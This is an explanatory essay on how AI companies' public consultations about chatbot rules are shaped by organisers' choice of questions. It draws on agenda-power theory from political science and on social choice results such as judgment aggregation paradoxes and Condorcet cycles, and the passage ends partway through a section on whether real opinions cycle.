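# Who chooses the questions when the public is asked how AI should behave

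## How the public is asked about AI behaviour, and where organisers make choices

Since 2023, AI companies and research groups have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave, and have used the answers to write or revise the rules that chatbots learn to follow. The main exercises take place online and involve between five hundred and about a thousand people. Participants vote on proposed rules, rank several possible replies to a user's message, or describe their values to an interviewing program. The organiser (the company, research team or contractor that designs and runs the exercise) decides beforehand what participants will see, and that decision can affect which values end up in the results.

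### How rules reach a chatbot

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to improve its predictions. The model can then continue almost any text, including abuse and bad medical advice. In a second stage, post-training, developers turn it into an assistant with particular manners and limits, and someone has to supply the standard for how it should behave.

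Human judgement is one source of a chatbot's behaviour. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the usual procedure. People, mostly paid labellers, compare possible replies and mark the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any reply, and the developers then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of judgements in the millions. Nobody writes down a rule at any stage, so an outsider who wants to know which values went in can only search the comparisons.

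The other source is a written list of principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed a method called Constitutional AI that uses such a list. Its developers write instructions of the form "choose the response that is more X", a language model applies them to pairs of replies, and its choices replace the labellers' choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for a written list on the grounds that the public can understand and debate it far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

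Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "alignment target" for what a model is trained towards, which they define as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a number that training increases. For most purposes, one can think of it as the document or organised data that developers train a model to follow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published such a document, the Model Spec, since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models towards the document and evaluates them against it, but uses no single technique to teach all the behaviour it describes. Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution, which it replaced with a much longer text in January 2026. In that text, *Claude's Constitution*, the company calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude.

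### Why companies began to ask

Employees write these documents. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people there have contributed text, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. This process is fairly open by corporate standards, but it takes place inside one company, whose product people use all over the world.

Both companies have acknowledged the difficulty. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an account of the company's first public exercise, says that writing the principles down exposed the "outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by saying that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI had already begun funding experiments in May 2023, when it announced grants of $100,000 for teams with democratic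 methods for setting AI rules. Nearly a thousand teams applied for ten places, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One of the winners built the interviewing chatbot that Klingefjord and colleagues used. In January 2024 the company set up a Collective Alignment team.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a company wants public guidance on how its chatbot should talk about health. It first chooses the subject, asking about the chatbot's replies to health questions but not about whether the company may sell what users reveal about their illnesses. Perhaps nobody remarks on the omission. Next it picks cases, such as a man who writes that he feels fine and wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. Staff then word the question. "How careful should the assistant be with this man?" leads people to think first about caution, while "How far should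 the assistant respect this man's decision?" leads them to think first about his right to choose. Finally, the company decides how people can answer, for example by ranking four finished replies, choosing from a row of buttons, or writing in an empty box.

The company takes these four steps before the first participant logs on, and together they determine what the public will judge. Three more steps follow.

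Collecting the public's views is the stage that looks most like democracy. In the 2023 exercise that Anthropic ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a web page invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and after thirty votes they could add statements for others to vote on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,002 participants, 1,127 contributed statements and 38,252 votes.

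Then comes aggregation, the step from many answers to one result. Huang and colleagues wanted rules that people of different outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into groups according to how they had voted, and found two. The team then gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

To score a statement, one estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with it, then multiplies the probabilities together. With two groups, a statement supported by 90% of one and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The cut-off was not based on anything the public said. The team took the 95 top-ranked public statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, because it expected the training software to work best with a list of the same length as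 the existing one.

OpenAI aggregated participants' views quite differently in 2025. Participants ranked replies, a reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and the two rankings matched about 80% of the time. Researchers and models used the disagreements to propose amendments to the Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

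The last step, if it happens at all, is to train a model on the results. Klingefjord and colleagues left the training algorithm to later work. Anthropic did train a model on the public's list, after rewriting each statement in the "choose the response" form, and trained a second model on its own list for comparison. The public's model showed less social bias than the other and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic trained both models with the same prompts, the sample messages on which a grader model applies the principles. It later judged that this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts and so little effect on training. Organisers therefore choose cases twice, first for the participants to judge and then, much less visibly, for the model to learn from.

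### The four choices, and what lies next to them

The remit of a public exercise is the range of subjects it is allowed to address. A matter lies outside the remit if participants could not affect the outcome on it even if all of them wanted to. An organiser can set this boundary in the invitation, or later, when moderators delete contributions as irrelevant.

A case is a particular situation, usually a user's message to a chatbot, that participants are asked to judge. Cases represent the remit, since nobody can judge every message a chatbot might receive. The share of each kind of case is the case mix. An exercise on health advice might have nine cases about patients who refuse treatment and one about diet. Reversing those numbers would change the case mix greatly but leave the remit the same. Some exercises don't use cases. The 2023 exercise asked for general rules, and the statements already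 on the page largely took the place of cases.

Wording covers the text the organiser uses to present the case and ask the question. A new wording can be hard to tell from a new case, so it is useful to check whether the situation itself has changed. The case changes if the man with the blood-pressure tablets becomes a woman of eighty with a recent stroke, but only the wording changes if the question about him says "stopping medication" instead of "refusing treatment".

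Offered answers are the responses that participants can give and that the organiser will count. A free-text box adds to them only to the extent that someone uses what participants write in it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply and could also write their own, but no other participant saw or rated the written-in criteria.

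Other design decisions, easily confused with these four, also shape the results. One is who takes part. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the survey firm's tools did not allow it. They also screened out people who had not come across generative AI. Another decision is how to brief participants before they answer. OpenAI's participants judged replies without having to read the Model Spec, while a citizens' assembly might have spent a weekend on it. A third is how to convert the results into training, including the cut-offs, rewritings and internal reviews.

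These choices are worth separating because getting one right does not improve the others. Organisers put much of their effort into sampling, and critics often focus on it too, objecting that participants are too American, too online or too fond of AI. Even a perfect random sample of humanity would give a more accurate measure of what people think about the chosen cases without changing how those cases were chosen.

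### The main exercises

Three exercises have asked the public directly how chatbots should behave. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth exercise, on AI safety policy. Participants divided a budget among competing priorities, sometimes in person and sometimes through an AI agent that argued for them.

| Exercise | Sponsor | Participants | Who wrote the questions | Reported by |
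|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and CIP | 1,002 US adults | Organisers wrote the invitation and 21 opening statements; participants added more | Huang and colleagues |
| Moral Graph Elicitation, 2023 | Meaning Alignment Institute, with an OpenAI grant | 500 Americans | Researchers supplied three cases; a language model asked the follow-up questions | Klingefjord and colleagues |
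| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI selected the cases and the replies to rank | OpenAI |
| Pluralistic agents, 2026 | Google DeepMind and University of Chicago | 746 people in the US | Researchers set six topics with four priorities each | Anthis and colleagues |

Two other studies nearly fit this section. In Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up to OpenAI's study, 982 people, most of them from the original group, ranked new replies to 140 of the old cases, so the follow-up added opinions but no new questions. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists a March 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The study covered 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but Anthropic did not run it to collect rules for the chatbot's behaviour.

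### Bottom-up, after a first step at the top

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish top-down approaches, in which philosophical theories or experts supply the norms for an AI system, from bottom-up approaches, in which the people the system affects decide them. Organisers of public exercises present their work as bottom-up. Huang and colleagues credit their voting platform with "bottom-up emergence" of perspectives, and CIP described the result as one of the first cases of the public, as a group, intentionally directing a large language model's behaviour.

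Yet in every row of the table, the organiser moved first. The notation that Klingefjord and colleagues use for their method makes this unusually plain:

$$\text{MGE}:(S,U)\to(C,V,E)$$

*S* is the set of scenarios, their term for cases, and *U* is the set of participants. The process uses these to produce moral contexts *C*, values *V*, and judgements *E* that one value is wiser than another in a given context. Participants supply the values and judgements, and a language model derives the contexts from the scenarios. The scenarios are inputs, on the left of the arrow, and participants cannot change them.

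Theories of what makes such a process legitimate tend to start after the questions have been chosen. Steingrüber and Baum warn that an approach may be "democratic in name only", depending on the procedure that turns people's input into norms. They divide the work into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and combining them, and would have this done "for every scenario", which assumes that someone has already supplied the scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it gathered input from an appropriate group and counted it appropriately. A process could fully meet that definition with badly chosen questions. Huang and colleagues defend their own process as fair because every participant has an equal ability to speak and vote, but that equality does not cover the organiser, who is not a participant.

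The organisers' influence doesn't necessarily make the exercises a sham, because participants need something to start from. When Anthropic and CIP ran pilots with no example statements, confused participants proposed things unrelated to a chatbot's conduct. Organisers also keep control for longer in some exercises than in others. In 2023 participants could add statements for later participants to vote on, whereas in 2025 they were given a fixed set of cases. The organisers' initial choices might matter little, or they might settle most of the outcome. OpenAI acknowledged that the prompts it had selected "shaped the feedback", but didn't estimate how much.

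The effect of choosing the questions is hard to see from inside an exercise because no one has to be misled or pressured. Every participant can answer sincerely and the organiser can count every answer correctly, but different questions might still have produced a different list of values. Political scientists use the term "agenda power" for the ability to affect an outcome by choosing what people decide on, without changing their opinions or votes.

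## Power over what gets decided: the "second face of power"

The idea of agenda power came out of a dispute about who ran American cities. By the early 1960s, sociologists who studied a city usually reported that a small elite controlled it, while political scientists usually reported that many groups shared control. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that each camp's methods determined its findings in advance, and that both had missed a kind of power that does not appear in a record of decisions.

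### Counting who wins

Their main target was Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale. In 1957 Dahl had defined power by comparison with what would have happened anyway: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". He also proposed a way to put a number on it, as the difference between two probabilities:

$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w)$$

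Here *x* is something B might do, and *w* is something A might do to bring it about. In Dahl's example, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on national television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so *M* is 0.3.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by examining decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He measured influence by counting how often people got proposals adopted or blocked other people's. Different people led in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Under this method, anyone who suspects that a hidden clique holds power has to show which decisions it won, and against whom.

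David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that Dahl's critics attacked how he measured power in New Haven but hardly challenged his definition of it, which is broad enough to include control of the agenda. A company that asks the public about AI can therefore exercise power, as Dahl defines it, by choosing the questions, even if no one wins a recorded vote.

### What never comes to a vote

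In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the rules and habits of any organisation favour some conflicts and suppress others. He called this the "mobilization of bias" and wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". He also saw issues as competing for space on a crowded agenda, a contest that *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook essay on his book, calls the "conflict of conflicts". Any agenda leaves out nearly everything, so an omission is not suspicious in itself.

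Bachrach and Baratz turned Schattschneider's phrase into a claim about power. They argued that A exercises power over B by winning an open fight, but also by building up values and procedures that keep B from publicly raising any issue that would seriously hurt A. They called this second form the second face of power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they named the practice nondecision-making and described it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues.

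If nobody ever proposes a smoke ordinance because everyone knows how the council would receive it, the outcome is a nondecision. This differs from a decision to do nothing, which the council makes when it debates the ordinance and rejects it.

Bachrach and Baratz took their example from *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958), a study by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman of a rural American town they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professional people like themselves. As a result, no one heard their grievances or ruled on them.

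Nobody has to intend this result. Bachrach and Baratz thought Springdale's leaders may have kept the school officials quiet "indirectly and unconsciously". Their 1962 article described people who dominate a community without being aware of it, because no one has seriously challenged them. Staff at AI companies who choose cases about medical caution or political bias may likewise just be choosing what they work on every day.

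One part of their theory fits these exercises badly. In 1963 they restricted the word "power" to cases where one person gives way to another for fear of a penalty, but organisers don't threaten anyone. Their nearest category is manipulation, in which people comply without recognising the demand or its source, but organisers often publish their questions openly. Frey (1971), in *Comment*, observed that these definitions left them with no general word for all the ways one person can affect what another does. Dahl's wider sense of power is more useful for studying questionnaires.

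### Two steel towns in Indiana

The best-known attempt to find evidence of this kind of power is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to know why some cities with filthy air did nothing about it. He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly bad pollution. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

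East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary depended on one, U.S. Steel, and had a strong party organisation. According to Crenson, U.S. Steel's executives hardly took part in the pollution issue, neither fighting controls nor supporting them, and would-be reformers guessed at the company's reaction and held back. He then looked at 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

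Companies in the same region could also apply pressure directly. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, a pollution-control official, who complained in 1969 that a firm sometimes had only to phone a councilman and mention that it could move its plant, and the authorities would leave the rules unenforced. A researcher could in principle find out about such a call, but on Crenson's account the company in Gary didn't need to make one.

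The comparison is more informative than an anecdote because East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done under a less dominant employer. But it covers only one pair of towns, which differed in party politics as well as industry. The larger sample helps with these problems, though Geoffrey Debnam, a critic of the whole approach, complained that it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts".

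### Shaping wants, and setting the news agenda

Bachrach and Baratz assumed that the weaker party has a grievance but cannot get it heard. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes proposed a third face of power, which prevents the grievance from forming by shaping what people notice and want. *The Nature of Political Power*, a textbook chapter from Salt Lake Community College, illustrates all three faces with a bill to tax very large estates. Senators exercise the first face when they vote the bill down. The filibuster is an example of the second, because it in effect raises the number of votes the bill needs from 51 to 60. Campaigners exercise the third when they persuade people with little to leave that a "death tax" will fall on them.

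Lukes used Gary as evidence for his own view, arguing that nobody can have an interest in breathing poison. Baldwin objects that Lukes repeatedly assumed, without saying so, that cleaner air would not lead to job losses. Gary's steelworkers had reason to doubt that. *Time* reported that U.S. Steel, saying it could not yet control the smoke, shut ten old furnaces there and put 2,500 jobs at risk in a city where unemployment was already close to 15%. Workers who kept quiet about the air may have been weighing it against their wages. In his second edition, in 2005, Lukes accepted that people have several interests and that these conflict.

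Anyone who claims that third-face power has shaped what people want has to say what they would want otherwise. This is much harder than showing that people had a complaint and nowhere to take it. For example, years of using chatbots may have taught the public to regard some of the chatbots' habits as natural. A different questionnaire would not reveal that influence, and agenda power, as the term is used here, does not include it.

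Media researchers use "agenda-setting" in yet another sense, for the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. *Issue Framing, Agenda Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) begins with Walter Lippmann's 1922 argument that people understand the world through "pictures in their heads", some of which others have put there. A newspaper that sets the agenda in this sense changes its readers' priorities, but agenda power doesn't require such a change, as voting theorists have shown mathematically. The effect of a question's wording on the answers is also a separate matter.

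### How can anyone observe what did not happen?

Raymond Wolfinger thought that nobody could do research on nondecisions. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), he argued that the concept rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics and requires data that researchers can rarely get, and that the data they can get would not show who holds power.

The first difficulty is choosing what to study. Nelson Polsby, another defender of Dahl, pointed out that for every event, countless other things could have happened instead. Researchers have to decide which of these matter, and one who thinks a town ought to be arguing about property taxes will treat the absence of that argument as important. Polsby preferred to study goals that people openly pursue.

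Bachrach and Baratz themselves warned, in their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, that a researcher who has chosen a missing issue would learn little by asking people directly why they never raised it. The people involved might be unaware of what had happened, want to hide it, or be too preoccupied with having lost. Wolfinger objected that if a denial can't count against the theory, it is hard to see what evidence could.

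A group's silence is ambiguous evidence about its power. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, had a commission of prominent citizens to advise him on redevelopment, and it never vetoed his proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Wolfinger answered that Dahl had plenty of other evidence, and that by the early 1960s the commission had a local reputation for being under the mayor's control. Wolfinger's case seems stronger, but it rests on that other evidence, because the commission's silence is consistent with both explanations.

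Wolfinger also accused the two of stretching their definition until it covered everything. By 1970 they were defining a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. By that definition, a decision-maker would produce a nondecision every time he won. They even counted the support of Baltimore's leading business association for racial integration as a nondecision, because it widened the gap between middle-class and militant Black residents.

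Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, identified another confusion, between two ways an issue can be kept from coming up. Sometimes a person works behind the scenes to block it. At other times prevailing rules and values keep it down, and those can work against anybody, including the powerful. Bias of the second kind may well be real, but it is not obviously an exercise of power by anyone. Wolfinger had mentioned a study of Seattle in which most of the city's leading businessmen favoured a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure lost.

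### The reply, and how far it works

Bachrach and Baratz answered the basic objection, that nondecisions are invisible, in 1963, before most of their critics made it. They agreed that nondecisions can't be seen, but argued that researchers can look for latent issues, meaning grievances that people have but do not raise, and for the rules and values that suppress them. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they accused Debnam of contradicting himself by holding both that ordinary research methods could observe acts that suppress issues and that such acts are nonevents, which nobody can observe.

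Frey turned their answer into something closer to a procedure. Researchers first use theory or a comparison with similar places to establish that people had reason to raise a matter, then look for what stopped them. This also shortens Polsby's endless list, since nobody had any reason to attempt most of the things that never happen.

The reply refutes the charge that there is nothing to observe, because the school officials of Springdale existed and so did their complaint. But it can't show that the complaint would have succeeded if they had voiced it. Vidich and Bensman's own book gives reason to doubt either answer. As Wolfinger noted, it also describes how Springdale's village board gave way whenever a local club gathered enough support for a measure, because the members feared rival candidates at the next election. The school officials might therefore have won. Finding out would require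 the other half of Dahl's subtraction, the probability of the outcome under different conditions, which can't be observed in a single town's history.

The reply also does not help where nobody complains. Bachrach and Baratz admitted in 1975 that defining people's interests by what they themselves wanted might be too narrow for such cases.

### A test for a choice of questions

Dahl asked what would otherwise have happened. Bachrach and Baratz looked for a grievance, and Debnam insisted on knowing whether anyone was responsible. Put together, these yield a test that an outsider can apply to a public exercise. An organiser has exercised agenda power through a choice of questions if three conditions hold:

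1. Discretion: the organiser could have chosen different questions.
2. Difference: another defensible choice would have given a different result.
3. Exclusion: some people affected by the chatbot had a concern that they could not get into the exercise.

The word "defensible" is there because anyone can change a result by asking an absurd question. A choice is defensible if someone with the organiser's stated aim could justify it in public.

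The test does not address motive. The political theorist Keith Dowding has argued that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, not powerful. Lukes and a co-author criticise this distinction in *Power and Luck*. An organiser whose innocent questions happen to produce a convenient answer could claim to be lucky in Dowding's sense. But an organiser who learns that the questions matter, and can change them but doesn't, is no longer merely lucky.

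An exercise can meet some of the conditions and not others. When participants can add proposals, as in Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the organiser may still steer the result through the opening statements, even if it shuts out no concern within the remit. An omission may also shut people out without changing the result. Those people can still object to how the organiser treated them, and Dahl himself later made citizens' control of the agenda a requirement of democracy.

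Difference is the condition that defeated the students of cities, and it is where public exercises on AI have a great advantage. Nobody could run Gary's history again without U.S. Steel. Anyone who can pay for a thousand participants can run an online exercise again with other questions. The organiser would divide new recruits at random between two sets of questions and keep everything else the same, including the method of turning answers into rules. The recruits have to be new, since people who have already worked through one set would carry its concerns into the other. Dahl's subtraction then becomes something one can estimate:

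$$D = P(r \mid q_1) - P(r \mid q_2)$$

Here *r* is support for a particular rule, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two sets of questions. With 500 people in each group and support near one half, if the questions had no effect, the gap between the groups would be within about six percentage points 19 times out of 20. A gap of fifteen points would be hard to explain by anything except the questions.

Comparing whole lists of rules takes more care, because a small shift in support can push a rule over or under a cut-off. A sensible precaution is to give the same questions to two separate samples and see how much the list changes by chance.

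Testing the other two conditions requires records rather than experiments. Drafts, rejected cases and instructions to contractors can show how much discretion an organiser had. Deleted comments, unused free-text answers and interviews with affected people before the exercise starts can show whose concerns were left out. Unlike the grievances in Springdale, much of this evidence is already in a company's files, but outsiders can see it only if the company releases it. Polsby's difficulty also remains, because an experiment can compare only the questions that somebody has thought to write. People outside the organiser's staff should probably help write them.

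### A hospital asks about tone

A hypothetical hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions after they go home. Its communications office recruits a panel of 400 former patients and asks whether the chatbot's tone should be warm, brisk or formal. Most choose warm, and the hospital announces that patients have shaped its new assistant. The panel never discussed whether the hospital should use a chatbot for this work.

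The communications office wrote the questions, so it appears to have had discretion over what to ask. But the hospital's director may have already signed the contract and told the office not to ask about the purchase. In that case, the director had the power over the omission, and a complaint to the communications office would be misdirected.

To test for a difference, the hospital recruits another 400 former patients and first asks them whether it should use a chatbot at all, then asks about tone. Suppose 60% say they want a nurse to deal with anything about medicines. The panel's advice is now to keep the chatbot away from medicines, which nobody could have said by choosing between warm and brisk. The answers about tone might also change, since people who have just thought about dosage errors may care less about warmth. If nine in ten had approved of the chatbot for every kind of question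 and still wanted it warm, leaving out the first question would have made no difference, and the test would fail at this point.

The exercise also excluded a concern that patients had raised. Several members of the original panel wrote "I want to talk to a person" in the comment box, and staff filed these remarks as off topic. Other patients had already complained on the wards about losing the nurses' telephone line. If the hospital had asked around and found nobody who minded, the panel's silence on the subject would have been ordinary agreement.

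All three conditions hold, though no one in the communications office meant to keep anything from the patients. They asked about tone because their office deals with tone.

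## How the choice of questions can change a result when no opinion changes

Whoever chooses the questions in a public exercise can change the result in at least four ways. One is arithmetic, and the other three come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into joint decisions.

### The mix of cases

Imagine an exercise, with invented figures, on whether a chatbot should put a user's autonomy first, that is, respect the user's own decision even when it looks unwise. When users ask for medical advice, 80% of participants put autonomy first. When users write in acute distress, only 30% do. The organiser averages over all the cases to get overall support *S*:

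$$S=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here *w*ₖ is the share of cases of type *k*, and *s*ₖ is the support for autonomy in those cases. With two medical cases for every distress case, *S* is 63%, and the organiser can truthfully report that most answers put autonomy first. Reversing that ratio lowers *S* to 47%, and the organiser can then truthfully report that most answers do not put autonomy first.

With two types of case, the difference between the results equals the change in one type's share of the set multiplied by the gap in support between the types. Here that is one third of 50 points, or about 17 points. The mix has no effect if people answer the same way in every kind of case, and it has the most effect when their answers depend heavily on the situation, which is probably where a company most needs guidance. By changing the mix, the organiser can get any result from 30% to 80%, but none outside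 that range. The majority changes sides when medical cases fall below 40% of the set.

Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the organiser repeats the exercise two years later, and support has risen by five points in both types of case, to 85% and 35%. If the mix of cases has changed from two-to-one to one-to-two, overall support falls from 63% to 52%. Anyone who saw only the overall figures would think the public had become less supportive of autonomy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

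Reporting each type separately removes much of the problem, and "yes for medical advice, no in distress" is a more useful finding than either average. But someone still has to decide what counts as a type, since people may also answer differently about stopping blood-pressure tablets than about refusing chemotherapy. A company that wants one general rule also has to weight the types. It could weight them by how often such messages arrive or by how much harm a bad reply would do, and the formula doesn't determine which is better.

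The choice of cases can change the result of any exercise that averages over them. In 2025, OpenAI found that participants' rankings matched those based on the Model Spec about 80% of the time. That figure is an average over prompts OpenAI selected, and a more contentious set might well have lowered it. Klingefjord and colleagues had less of this problem because they attached each value to a context instead of pooling everything into one score. In their method, the choice of cases mainly affects which contexts receive any values. Anthropic's participants in 2023 judged general statements, so the choice of cases mattered only later, in the prompts used for training.

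### Asking for the reasons or for the verdict

Suppose three blocs of equal size consider whether a chatbot should alert someone when a user seems to be in danger. They agree that it should do so only if it can reliably recognise danger and if, given that ability, alerting someone would be right, but they differ on whether these conditions hold.

| | The model can tell when a user is in danger | If it can, it should alert someone | It should alert someone |
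|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An organiser who asks about the two premises finds that two thirds of people accept each one, and can infer that the public wants alerts. An organiser who asks directly about alerts finds that two thirds oppose them. The results differ because a different majority accepts each premise, and only the first bloc accepts both.

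Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) also describes a version in an employee-owned company, where the employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Two of three employees think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work and two think the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the company decides by majority vote on each premise, it will approve the sacrifice even though all three oppose it.

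List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends well beyond majority voting. They considered any method that turns individuals' yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions into a set of group judgements, and they asked for three things:

- Universal domain: the method accepts every combination of individual views, provided each person's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it gives no particular person special weight.
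- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on what people think of that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

No method with these properties can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them, so a group has to give something up. It can, for example, vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, which abandons systematicity. But somebody has to decide which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about that. A participant who is certain that chatbots should never alert anyone may treat this as a premise and revise their other answers to fit.

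Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows how a chairman could change a board's conclusion by changing the questions it votes on. The chairman of a central bank's board wants it to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members think they won't. He replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. A different majority says yes to each, and together the two answers commit the board to the conclusion that prices will rise, though most members still disagree.

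Changing the voting rule cannot fully prevent this without making the rule unacceptable in other ways. Dietrich calls a set of rules fully insensitive to the agenda if changing the agenda can never reverse a group judgement, whether the group voted on it directly or it follows from other votes. He proved that when an agenda has more than one issue, only two kinds of rule meet this standard while giving complete and consistent judgements. One makes a single person a dictator, and the other returns the same answer whatever people think. Weaker forms of protection are possible on some agendas, including those whose questions are steps on a single scale. For example, if an organiser asks whether the chatbot should raise the alarm after one warning sign, after two or after three, anyone who accepts one sign will also accept two, and the majority answers will be consistent.

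Dietrich's result concerns what can happen under some pattern of opinion, which may be rare. For premises and conclusions, a rough calculation suggests that it isn't especially rare. If people's views on two premises are unrelated, the share who accept both is the product of the two levels of support, so premises with 60% and 70% support yield a conclusion with 42%. Whenever two unrelated premises each have between 50% and 70% support, both have majority support but the conclusion doesn't. With three premises, the upper limit rises to about 79%. Views on related subjects are seldom completely unrelated, so the real gap may be smaller or larger.

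This mechanism is present in the main exercises, though nobody describes it that way. In 2023 Anthropic and CIP asked for general principles and left the model to interpret them in each conversation, which resembles voting on premises. OpenAI's participants in 2025 ranked finished replies, which is closer to voting on conclusions. The same people could have endorsed a set of principles in one exercise and rejected the replies that follow from them in the other. Hitzig and colleagues' study collected both ratings of criteria and rankings of replies, so researchers could use its data to look for such conflicts.

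A high threshold gives some protection against inconsistent results. List and Pettit report that with *k* propositions, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees that the accepted ones are consistent. For three propositions, that means more than two thirds. Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723 for group-aware consensus implies at least 72% agreement in each group, if the estimates are accurate. For any three accepted principles, at least a sixth of the participants must then agree with all three. The public's list had 95 principles, and for any four of them, there may be nobody who accepts all four.

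### The order of votes

In another invented example, three groups of equal size rank three ways a chatbot could handle a risky request: answer it, refer the user to a professional, or refuse.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Answer | Refer | Refuse |
| Bloc 2 | Refer | Refuse | Answer |
| Bloc 3 | Refuse | Answer | Refer |

Two of the three blocs prefer answering to referring, two prefer referring to refusing, and two prefer refusing to answering. Voting theorists call this circular majority preference a Condorcet cycle. If the organiser holds two votes and the winner of the first goes on to the second, the option held back until the second vote always wins. The organiser can therefore get any of the three results by choosing which option to hold back. To get refusal, for example, the organiser first puts answering against referring. Answering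 wins, then loses to refusing.

Richard McKelvey showed that an organiser can have much more influence than in the three-option case when proposals vary along several dimensions, such as how much detail the chatbot gives and how strongly it warns the user. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he considered voters who each have an ideal point and prefer proposals closer to it. Unless those ideal points are arranged with unusual symmetry, every proposal loses to some other, and a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider class of preferences. A chairman who knows what everyone wants can therefore, in principle, lead a group to almost any outcome, though in practice it is much easier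 to move the group towards the middle of its members' opinions than away from it.

Order also matters for connected yes-or-no questions. *The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over such questions, considers a group that takes them one at a time and skips any that its earlier decisions have already settled. The result can depend on the order whenever the majority answers contradict one another. In the example about alerts, the group votes on two of the three questions, and whichever two it votes on, the answers settle the third against the majority's view. If the group starts with the premises, it ends up in favour of alerts. If it starts with alerts, it rejects them, then agrees that the model can recognise danger, and so has to conclude that even a model with that ability should stay silent.

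### Whether real opinions run in circles

The political scientist William Riker drew on results like McKelvey's to argue, in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), that the outcome of a vote may reflect who controlled the agenda more than what the public wanted. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) by re-examining the historical cycles that Riker and others had reported, including some in the American disputes over slavery. He argued that nearly all of them rested on misreadings of the evidence and that cycles of practical importance are rare.

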